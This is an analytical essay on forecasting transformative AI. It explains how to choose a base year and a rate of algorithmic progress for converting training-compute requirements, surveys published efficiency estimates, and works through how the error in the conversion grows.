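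In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes recent models capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also have about the same loss, but Lorica gives their scores as 127 and 149.

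The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902, but in Kaplan's figures it scores 12 points lower on the index. A forecaster would therefore assign GPT-4.5 more effective compute than o3 based on perplexity, but less based on the index.

They also differ by almost two years on when progress sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's data by the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then about seven times faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier break in its index of many benchmarks. Growth in the best score rose by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Neither trend is a rate of algorithmic progress,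 since both include the effect of bigger training runs.

Perplexity also has a more technical weakness. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, though it could be extremely capable. Nobody would build that model by accident, but the paper also mentions changes that a developer might make for good reasons, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens or a training objective other than predicting the next token. These changes can make perplexities hard to compare across years.

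#### What follows for rates based on perplexity

A rate of algorithmic progress based on perplexity suits a compute requirement defined by perplexity. The Direct Approach is the clearest case, because it bases its requirement on how close to perfect prediction a model must come. Post-training improvements don't reduce the compute needed to reach the required loss, so the conversion factor for this estimate should exclude them.

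The same rate is probably too low for biological anchors and the Full Takeoff Model, which are about what AI can do in the economy. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, written in May 2025, guesses that overall algorithmic progress over the previous two years was about 4.5-fold a year, and that progress on loss alone was somewhat below threefold a year. Over three years, 4.5-fold annual progress compounds to a factor of 91, compared with 27 for threefold.

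In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to measure more directly the gains that perplexity misses. Among models with the same perplexity before post-training, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the improvement (35% to 75%) didn't depend on better text prediction.

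Doubling a perplexity-based rate on this evidence would be a mistake. Some of the 6.9 points probably came from more compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time, neither of which makes training more efficient. The models also date from January 2025 to July 2026, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed frontier models. A perplexity-based rate should omit less in a conversion from 2020 to 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

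#### Benchmarks and economic tasks

Benchmark scores reflect every ingredient in the table above, so they suit forecasts of TAI better. They are also easier to inflate, since a developer can train on material that resembles the test. The resulting gain looks like algorithmic progress but does not bring AI closer to automating jobs.

An economic measure would avoid this. Davidson defines partial progress towards AGI as the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary workflow changes and could make them within a year. This measure is close to what forecasters care about, but Davidson concedes that the share will be hard to measure. It was also close to zero in 2020, which leaves very little to compare across years. For now, forecasters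 can use an economic task to define the target and benchmarks to estimate the conversion factor.

### Training efficiency and the price of a score

Epoch AI has also published a much faster rate that is easy to mistake for the rate of algorithmic progress. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

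This is the price of running a finished model, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to training, such as cheaper chips or competitors undercutting each other. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

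*The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes a five- to tenfold annual fall in the price of running models to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms together. It attributes about threefold a year to algorithms alone, and that gain is in running models, not training them.

Price and training efficiency can also move in opposite directions. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that developers who want cheap inference (running the model for users) train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla law recommends. With that law's exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, a model a quarter of the recommended size can reach the same loss with about 11.5 times as much data. Each token then costs roughly a quarter as much to produce, but training takes nearly three times as much compute.

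The 13-fold rate should therefore never be used to convert training requirements. Over three years it would divide a requirement by about 2,200, turning 10^35 FLOP into 5 × 10^31. A threefold rate would give 4 × 10^33, about 80 times as much.

### If the old methods could never get there

Old methods may be unable to match new ones with any amount of compute, although every choice so far has assumed that they could. For example, an old method's benchmark score might level off at 60 however large the training run. A new method might need 10 times less compute than the old one to reach a score of 50, and 10,000 times less to reach 59. There is no ratio for a score of 70, because the old method never reaches it.

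Critics of biological anchors have objected to the unit itself. If 2020 methods would have run into diminishing returns well short of transformative AI, then "the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms" is either astronomically large or undefined, and dividing it by a modest conversion factor would give another meaningless number. The problem gets worse over longer periods, as researchers move from one paradigm to another.

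Defenders reply that the unit doesn't require anyone to push an old method that far. Researchers can compare each year's best methods with the previous year's, at a level of performance that both can reach, and multiply the yearly factors:

factor from 2020 to 2023 = (2020 to 2021) × (2021 to 2022) × (2022 to 2023)

When one method stops improving, researchers switch to another, and the next yearly factor includes the switch. The unit requires only a smooth trend in the best available methods. Economists similarly link price indexes when new goods replace old ones.

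The reply works for the conversion factor, but it doesn't fully justify the compute requirement. That also depends on where TAI lies on the linked scale, which Cotra set by estimating how large a training run would have been enough with methods close to those of 2020. If no such run would have been enough, linking the years can't correct her estimate. Davidson states that his framework assumes developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up approaches within the current paradigm.

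The trend may not be smooth either. The breaks in Epoch AI's index in 2024 and in OpenAI's perplexity in 2026 suggest that a forecaster could easily extrapolate the wrong slope. For a conversion from 2020 to 2023, the objection seems manageable, because the leading language models of both years were Transformers that learned by predicting text. The objection is stronger for a conversion from 2020 to 2026, because reasoning models arrived in between. In that case, a fresh estimate of the requirement based on recent methods would be more useful than multiplying many yearly factors.

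### A definition to write down

The following definition would work for a forecast of AGI. It uses published methods because outsiders can measure them, and benchmarks because they reflect the effects of post-training. Two years is the low end of Cotra's allowance for experiments. A forecaster whose only available rate comes from perplexity should replace the definition's final sentence with a statement saying so.

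"2023 algorithms" means the methods developers had published by the end of 2023, including architecture, optimizer, model-to-data balance, data selection and post-training. The definition allows up to two years of tuning these methods for a larger training run, but no new ideas. The training requirement is the total pretraining and post-training FLOP these methods would need to produce a model that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional and costs no more to run than the professional's pay. The conversion factor from an earlier year is the product of the yearly factors in between. Each yearly factor is the training FLOP one year's methods need to reach a given score on a fixed set of benchmarks, divided by the FLOP the next year's methods need, with the same limit on computation per answer.

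## Choosing a rate of algorithmic progress

Once a forecaster has settled the base years and the definition, the result depends on how fast algorithms improve. Published estimates for training range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, and Cotra assumed less than 1.3-fold for some of her anchors. The estimates vary partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure quite different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

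Some studies report the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve, and others report an annual gain. A halving time of h months is equivalent to an annual gain of 2^(12/h), or about 3.6/h orders of magnitude (OOM). For example, a halving time of 12 months is equivalent to a twofold annual gain, or 0.3 OOM.

### Early measurements from image recognition

The 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown is now mostly of historical interest, but its details still matter because Cotra relied on it. In their results, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. The target was to have the right label among the top five guesses for 79.1% of images, and they mostly used ready-made open-source versions of the networks. EfficientNet, the most efficient 2019 design, needed 22 times fewer passes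 through the training images, and each pass took half as much compute.

Hernandez and Brown could count operations directly, whereas later studies mostly depend on estimates of other people's training runs. Their result still depends somewhat on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, but the halving time would have lengthened only slightly, to about 17 months. The choice of task is a bigger limitation, since the study measures how little compute researchers needed to match an image classifier from 2012.

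Ho and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model, inspired by scaling laws, to computer vision results instead of retraining old networks. They used the model to divide the improvement between compute, data and algorithms, and found that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. Both studies cover image recognition, so the method and the level of performance can apparently change the estimate from 16 months to nine.

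### Language models up to 2023

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues. They collected results for over 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and could use about 231. For each of these, they knew the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and how well the model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. They fitted their equations for effective parameters and effective data to these results.

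The fit gives one halving time for the parameters a model needs (T_N) and another for the data it needs (T_D). Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Algorithmic progress is estimated to halve the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is close to the eight months that would result if algorithms halved the parameters needed every two years and the data needed every year. The estimate is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction in compute per year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

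That interval covers only the uncertainty within one preferred equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions. Pooling the ten that predicted best gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to 256-fold and 1.6-fold a year. The rate is difficult to estimate because better algorithms and bigger training runs arrived together, so their effects on the models are hard to separate in the data.

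The equation also assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Anson Ho calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, or about 1.1-fold a year. But Whitfill's 2025 statistical estimate with Snodin and Becker was threefold a year, with a 95% interval of two- to 40-fold. The objection seems a better reason for wide error bars than for a lower central figure.

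Ho and colleagues also deliberately left out post-training, and they couldn't separate better algorithms from better data. Their rate is an average over 11 years, and they say their method can't reliably measure progress over shorter periods. They estimate that the Transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold gain, equal to almost two years of average progress, so a conversion that spans 2017 may need a larger factor than the average rate gives. Because they found no clear slowdown afterwards, the average is still a reasonable starting point for 2020 to 2023.

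### Estimates from benchmark scores

The main alternative is to hold benchmark performance fixed, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If two models took different tests, other models that took both can connect them, and each model ends up with a single capability score, C. The paper then assumes that

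C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k measures how much capability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same, and b measures how good the methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, this gives a rate of algorithmic progress of exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. The result is very sensitive to k. A lower k gives a faster rate, because if extra compute adds less capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement.

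The paper estimates k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and progress of fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. Tracking the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate from sixfold to ninefold a year.

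#### Catching up with an existing model

The fastest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher set a series of score thresholds on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives about 60-fold.

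The individual lines vary a lot. The compute needed fell by a factor of 8.6 a year at a score of 20, and by about 30,000 a year at 45. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that algorithms didn't improve by an order of magnitude in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which both used a lot of compute, were driving the whole result. Scher showed that they weren't by rerunning the analysis without them, which gave an average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold.

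A simpler comparison also suggests fast progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. But newer models reason at length before answering, so they take more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training. Their developers may also have trained them on material closer to the tests. After weighing other evidence, Scher guesses that the overall reduction is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of two- to 200-fold.

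Scher states that all this measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after a model has first reached it. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute used to train the original BERT model. The developer of the first model at a new level can't use distillation in this way.

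### Where the estimates agree

In Epoch AI's review, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Epoch AI's topic page, *AI software progress*, lists work up to September 2026 but no general estimate later than Ho's.

Ho has little confidence in his exact number and says it might change from day to day. Tenfold progress a year implies a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain it. He thinks better training data explains most of the gain.

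*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* proposes that a few inventions save more compute as training runs grow, which could also produce a fast measured rate without a constant supply of new ideas.

Part of the difference between threefold and tenfold comes from post-training. Ho's review cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improves threefold a year. Multiplying that by threefold for pretraining gives ninefold, which is close to his guess of tenfold. But Anthropic gives no reasoning for its figure, so the match is only weak evidence for his guess.

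*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) uses a narrower definition and gives a much lower rate, about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. This excludes savings from better data and a better choice of model size, both of which can lower a training requirement. The rate is a reasonable estimate of progress in the learning procedure alone, but it is too narrow for most conversions.

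Similar estimates may describe different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures with halving times of six to eight months. Epoch AI's figure is for pretraining. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year. The threefold annual rate from *The Price of Progress* is for the cost of running models. A forecaster who treats these as three measurements of one quantity will be too confident in the threefold rate.

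| Estimate | What stays fixed | Annual gain (interval) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Performance in computer vision | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining performance | 3 (2 to 40) | 7.6 months |
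| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Scher | Benchmark score, with catch-up | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |
| Gundlach | Performance, with data and model size also fixed | 1.6 | 18 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability, with post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |

### The rates forecasters assumed

#### Cotra's six rates

Cotra had only the oldest of these measurements. She gave each anchor its own halving time and limited how far algorithms could improve on those of 2020.

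| Anchor | Halving time | Annual gain | Room to improve on 2020 | Median requirement by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.22 | 2 OOM | 10^26 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 1.26 | 2 OOM | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.26 | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1.41 | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^31 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 1.41 | 4 OOM | 10^34 |
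| Evolution | 2 years | 1.41 | 5 OOM | 10^36 |

All of these halving times are longer than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured. Cotra also had a second-hand summary of Katja Grace's 2013 study, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months for six older areas of computing. She started from both sources and deliberately chose longer halving times.

Astral Codex Ten quotes her reasons at length. The first is that researchers have to make progress towards a transformative model through proxies, whereas the measured problems were narrow and had simple scores that large groups of researchers could work on directly. She also thought that halving the compute for such a model might take progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, so improving only one would leave most of the compute requirement in place.

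The first of these reasons still applies to some extent. Developers do aim at benchmarks, and Ho says this is a reason to be slightly more sceptical of fast measured rates. The second reason looks weaker now that similar Transformer models handle text, images and computer use, so an improvement in one area often helps in the others.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her model. She expected many readers to change her assumptions, and thought some would assume faster progress.

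Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress need as much attention as her halving times. The medium-horizon anchor allows 3 OOM of progress, or about ten halvings. At one halving every two years, progress reaches that limit in about 2040. With Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months, it does so in 2027. A forecaster who updates the rate but keeps the old limit will therefore find that progress stops almost immediately. If measured progress carries over to transformative models at all, her smaller limits are probably too low.

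#### Davidson's rate

Davidson's assumption of a doubling every 2.5 years, or 1.3-fold a year, falls in the middle of Cotra's range. Yet Davidson writes that software is "already doubling roughly once per year" when he discusses how fast AI might go from AGI to superintelligence. The two figures can be consistent if the faster one describes measured efficiency and the slower one describes progress towards AGI. According to Ho's review, Davidson lowered the rate for a reason similar to Cotra's.

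In the Full Takeoff Model, the rate of algorithmic progress starts at 1.3-fold and then changes with research spending and automation. Replacing the starting rate with a measured one therefore also changes the later rates.

#### The Direct Approach's discount

Epoch AI's Direct Approach makes a similar adjustment, but as an explicit parameter. The model multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision by a "domain transfer" factor. A factor of 1 would mean that algorithms for transformative AI improve as fast as those for vision. Epoch AI took the factor's distribution from an internal poll, with a median of about 0.66 and an 80% interval from roughly 0.36 to 1.24. Like Cotra, the researchers leaned towards slower progress than in vision, but they left some chance that it would be faster.

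The technical specification centres the vision rate on 0.55 OOM a year. Multiplying by 0.66 gives a median of about 0.37 OOM, or 2.3-fold, a year. But the main text cites Erdil and Besiroglu for a vision rate of 0.4 OOM, which would give only about 0.27 OOM, or 1.8-fold.

The mismatch probably comes from a change recorded in the update log. Until 31 July 2023, the vision rate came from another internal poll with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM, the same interval that the specification's numbers produce. Epoch AI then switched to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, apparently without updating the specification. Anyone who reproduces the forecast from the specification will therefore get somewhat faster progress than the main text implies.

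### Alexander's diagnosis

In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post on Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander concludes that her main error was the rate of algorithmic progress. He relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, which compares the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the data showed an improvement of 200% a year, or a tripling. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither forecaster had modelled.

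Alexander attributes the low estimate of algorithmic progress to the AlexNet benchmark. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found the simplest savings. He writes that later work found the apparent speed of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Frontier AI is a hard task with more savings left to find, so a rate taken from AlexNet was bound to be too low. On this view, Cotra should have raised the measured rate instead of lowering it.

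He is probably right that 30% was too low, but his numbers make parts of the argument look more secure than they are. The 30% figure fits Davidson better than Cotra, who assumed 41% a year for the anchor she weighted most heavily. The 200% figure is a rate for existing models, so it doesn't directly test Cotra's claim that progress towards a transformative model would be slower. Her forecast could also have been too late because her estimate of the training requirement was too high, and better data on algorithms can't rule that out.

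The blogger Nostalgebraist had already remarked in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on very little evidence, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had correctly guessed that progress would be faster. Hobbhahn also objected that using single fixed values for quantities such as the halving time made the model overconfident. The same objection applies to replacing 30% with exactly 200%.

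### Converting between past years

The best rate for converting between two past years is one that researchers measured over those years, on the kind of performance the requirement describes. The rate a forecaster assumed in 2020 is a poor substitute, even for converting that forecaster's own estimate. Cotra's halving times, for example, were predictions about the years after 2020, for which better evidence now exists.

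Threefold a year is a sensible central rate for 2020 to 2023. It rounds up Ho and colleagues' estimate, which uses data through 2023, and most of the gain from reasoning models came later. Epoch AI's review compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that used about the same training compute but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models, the difference implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The comparison uses only one benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a stronger model, but the result is consistent with a threefold rate.

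A range of two- to sixfold covers most of the reasonable disagreement. A forecaster who accepts Cotra's main argument and applies Epoch AI's factor of 0.66 to a threefold rate also gets roughly twofold, since 0.66 × 0.48 OOM is 0.32 OOM. Stating such a discount separately is clearer, because a reader who rejects the argument can then remove it. Tenfold is worth trying as a stress test, because some published intervals extend well beyond it.

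The catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold don't belong in this calculation. A training requirement describes a system that nobody has built, so there is no stronger model to distil it from. Scher argues that excluding distilled models is unprincipled, because developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. That is a fair point about how quickly a capability spreads after it first appears, but it doesn't show how much less compute the first transformative model would have needed with 2023 methods than with 2020 methods.

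For a conversion from 2023 to 2026, a threefold rate is probably too slow if the requirement concerns what AI can do. The sixfold and tenfold estimates rely more on recent models and include at least some post-training. Their wide intervals are another reason to prefer a new estimate of the requirement if one exists.

### Projecting forward

A forward projection should start from the recent rate because the projection covers future methods, including post-training. Ho's tenfold estimate, with a range of two- to 50-fold, is the most useful starting point for forecasts of what AI can do. Using the whole range as a probability distribution also avoids the single fixed values that Hobbhahn objects to.

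It is harder to estimate how long the rate will last. Ho reports that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If a single gain of that size falls within a two-year sample, it multiplies the measured annual rate by about 3.2, the square root of ten. Extending that rate for a decade assumes that developers will find an equally large gain every two years, which is possible but not shown by the measurement.

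The limit on progress matters more as the assumed rate rises. Tenfold progress each year for ten years would total 10 OOM, twice the highest limit Cotra allowed. The median limit in the Epoch AI model is about 5.2 OOM, counted from 2023, and progress at that rate would reach it in a little over five years. Nobody has measured the limit, so a forecaster should vary it along with the rate and count it from the same base year.

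The future rate may also depend on factors that a plain extrapolation leaves out. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that much of the measured gain comes from growing compute budgets, progress could slow once those budgets no longer grow about fourfold a year. Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research. For a projection of more than a few years, it seems better to use the recent rate only at the start and then model these effects, or at least to run one version in which progress slows and another in which it accelerates.

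## Calculating the conversion factor and its error

Once a forecaster has a base year and a rate of algorithmic progress, converting a training requirement takes one line of arithmetic. If T_a is the requirement with the algorithms of year a, the requirement with the algorithms of year b is

T_b = T_a / 10^(r(b − a))

where r is the rate in OOM a year. The conversion factor is the whole denominator. If b is earlier than a, the exponent is negative and the requirement rises, so the same formula converts a 2023 figure back to 2020.

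Published rates come in several units:

- For a yearly multiple m, r = log10(m). Threefold a year is 0.48 OOM a year.
- For a halving time of h months, r = 3.61/h. Eight months gives 0.45.
- For a total gain R over n years, r = log10(R)/n.
- For a number of doublings a year, the unit in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), r is that number times 0.301.
- For a growth rate in natural logarithms, such as α + β in the formula of Ho and colleagues, r is the rate divided by 2.30.

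Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years gives r = 0.235, or a halving time of 15.4 months. Their published figure of 16 months is slightly longer because they fitted a curve to all their data points rather than using only the first and last. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expresses the same rate as 1.76 OOM a year, about 60-fold a year, and a halving time of two months, which is useful for testing a spreadsheet.

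If the rate changes over time, the exponent becomes the sum of the yearly rates, or more exactly their integral:

T_b = T_a / 10^S, where S = ∫ r(t) dt from a to b

Suppose algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2023 and tenfold a year from 2023 to 2026. Then S is 1.43 + 3 = 4.43 OOM, and the conversion factor is 27,000. Applying the tenfold rate to all six years would give a factor of one million, which is 37 times too high.

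### Factors for three and six years

| Rate of progress | OOM a year | Factor over 3 years | Factor over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving in 2.5 years | 0.12 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Halving in 2 years | 0.15 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Halving in 16 months | 0.23 | 4.8 | 23 |
| Halving in 8 months | 0.45 | 23 | 512 |
| Threefold a year | 0.48 | 27 | 729 |
| Tenfold a year | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each six-year factor is the square of the three-year factor, so the ratio between the factors for two different rates is squared too. The fastest rate in the table gives a factor about 440 times as large as the slowest rate does over three years, and about 190,000 times as large over six.

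Small rounding of the annual rate matters much less. With the 8.4-month halving time that Ho and colleagues measured, the factors would be 20 over three years and 380 over six, instead of the 27 and 729 for threefold a year. The dates within each year can matter about as much as this rounding. At threefold a year, an extra half year multiplies the factor by 1.7, so a forecaster should count from the same point in both years.

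A forecaster who is unsure which of two rates to use should average the values of r rather than the factors. Rates of twofold and sixfold a year give three-year factors of 8 and 216. The average of these factors is 112, which mostly reflects the larger factor. Averaging the rates in OOM per year gives a factor of about 42.

### How the error grows

On a logarithmic scale, the conversion is a subtraction: log10 T_b = log10 T_a − r(b − a). The standard rule for combining errors, which the US standards agency NIST calls the law of propagation of uncertainty, multiplies the variance of each input by the square of its effect on the result. Raising log10 T_a by one unit raises the result by one, and raising r by one unit lowers it by b − a. If the two inputs are independent,

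Var(log10 T_b) = Var(log10 T_a) + (b − a)² × Var(r)

For many formulas the rule is only an approximation, but here it is exact, because both inputs enter linearly.

If r has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year, the conversion adds an error of 0.6 OOM (a factor of 4) over three years and 1.2 OOM (a factor of 16) over six years. With a central rate of threefold a year, the range within one standard deviation is about 7 to 107 for the three-year conversion factor and about 46 to 11,500 for the six-year factor.

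The value of 0.2 is close to what several published intervals imply. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time, which corresponds to about 0.19 OOM a year. The interval that Ho and colleagues give for language models corresponds to 0.14. The inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model imply about 0.25, since they include doubt about whether progress in vision carries over to transformative AI. Epoch AI's 2026 review gives the widest range, two- to 50-fold a year, which also covers post-training. All four conversions treat the rate as normally distributed in OOM, which is only approximately true.

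| Source of the interval | Standard deviation of r (OOM a year) | Error over 3 years | Error over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.42 OOM (factor of 2.6) | 0.84 OOM (7) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.19 | 0.57 OOM (3.7) | 1.1 OOM (14) |
| Worked example | 0.2 | 0.6 OOM (4) | 1.2 OOM (16) |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach model | 0.25 | 0.75 OOM (5.6) | 1.5 OOM (32) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | 0.55 | 1.65 OOM (45) | 3.3 OOM (2,000) |

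Experience suggests that the worked example's standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year is too small for a rate that a forecaster has to guess in advance. Astral Codex Ten described a case where forecast progress was 30% a year and measured progress was 200%. That gap is 0.36 OOM a year, or nearly two standard deviations.

The conversion error matters less when the original requirement is more uncertain. If the requirement's standard deviation is 3 OOM, as in Barnett's later estimate, a three-year conversion with the 0.2 figure raises it only to 3.06, and a six-year conversion to 3.23. If the standard deviation is 1 OOM, the same conversions raise it to 1.17 and 1.56. The rate of efficiency progress matters much more in models that don't start from a training requirement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating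 with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

#### When the inputs are not independent

A forecaster who regards general intelligence as a very hard problem may assume both a high requirement and slow progress. The two inputs are then negatively correlated, and the variance gains a term, −2(b − a) × Cov(log10 T_a, r), which is positive in this case. For a requirement with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, a correlation of −0.5 raises the three-year result from 3.06 to 3.34 OOM, a larger increase than the error in the rate causes by itself.

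The correlation could also be positive. Someone may expect a high requirement because 2020 methods were poor, and poor methods leave more room for improvement. A correlation of +0.5 would reduce the converted standard deviation to 2.75 OOM, below its value before conversion. Nobody has measured this correlation, so it seems best to assume independence and also test positive and negative correlations.

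#### Good and bad years

The variance formula treats r as constant but unknown. Real progress also has good and bad years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts on the cost histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. In their model, a mistake in the estimated rate repeats every year, so its variance grows with the square of the gap. Random yearly shocks partly cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to the gap. If K is the standard deviation of one year's shock, the formula becomes

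Var(log10 T_b) = Var(log10 T_a) + (b − a)² × Var(r) + (b − a) × K²

Farmer and Lafond found larger shocks in technologies that improved faster. Extending their fitted line to an improvement of threefold a year gives a K of about 0.37 OOM. That rate is somewhat beyond their fastest case, DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year. The shocks would contribute 0.64 OOM of error over three years, about as much as the error in the rate contributes in the worked example, and the total error would be 0.88 OOM. Over six years, the total would be 1.5 OOM instead of 1.2.

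These figures are rough because they apply a pattern in product costs to the efficiency of AI training. Even so, the simpler formula seems to understate the error when a forecaster applies a long-run average to a few specific years. A rate measured over exactly those years already includes their shocks, so the extra term is unnecessary.

### Choosing the target year

The error grows with the number of years between an estimate's base year and the target year, so a target near the existing base years introduces less error than the present year would. Converting the main estimates to 2023 means adjusting for at most three years of algorithmic progress, while converting them to 2026 means adjusting for three to six, and the rates for the later years are less certain.

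A target year of 2021 or 2022 would shorten the longest gap to two years. But with 2023, every estimate is either converted forward or left unchanged, and the language-model data of Ho and colleagues still cover the period.

The target year often makes no difference when the aim is only to measure how far two estimates disagree. Suppose one estimate assumes 2020 algorithms, the other assumes 2023 algorithms, and algorithmic progress cuts both requirements threefold each year. Conversion changes their ratio by a factor of 27 whether the target year is 2023, 2026 or 2050, because progress after 2023 divides both requirements by the same number. For the same reason, the conversion error in the ratio comes only from the three years between the base years.

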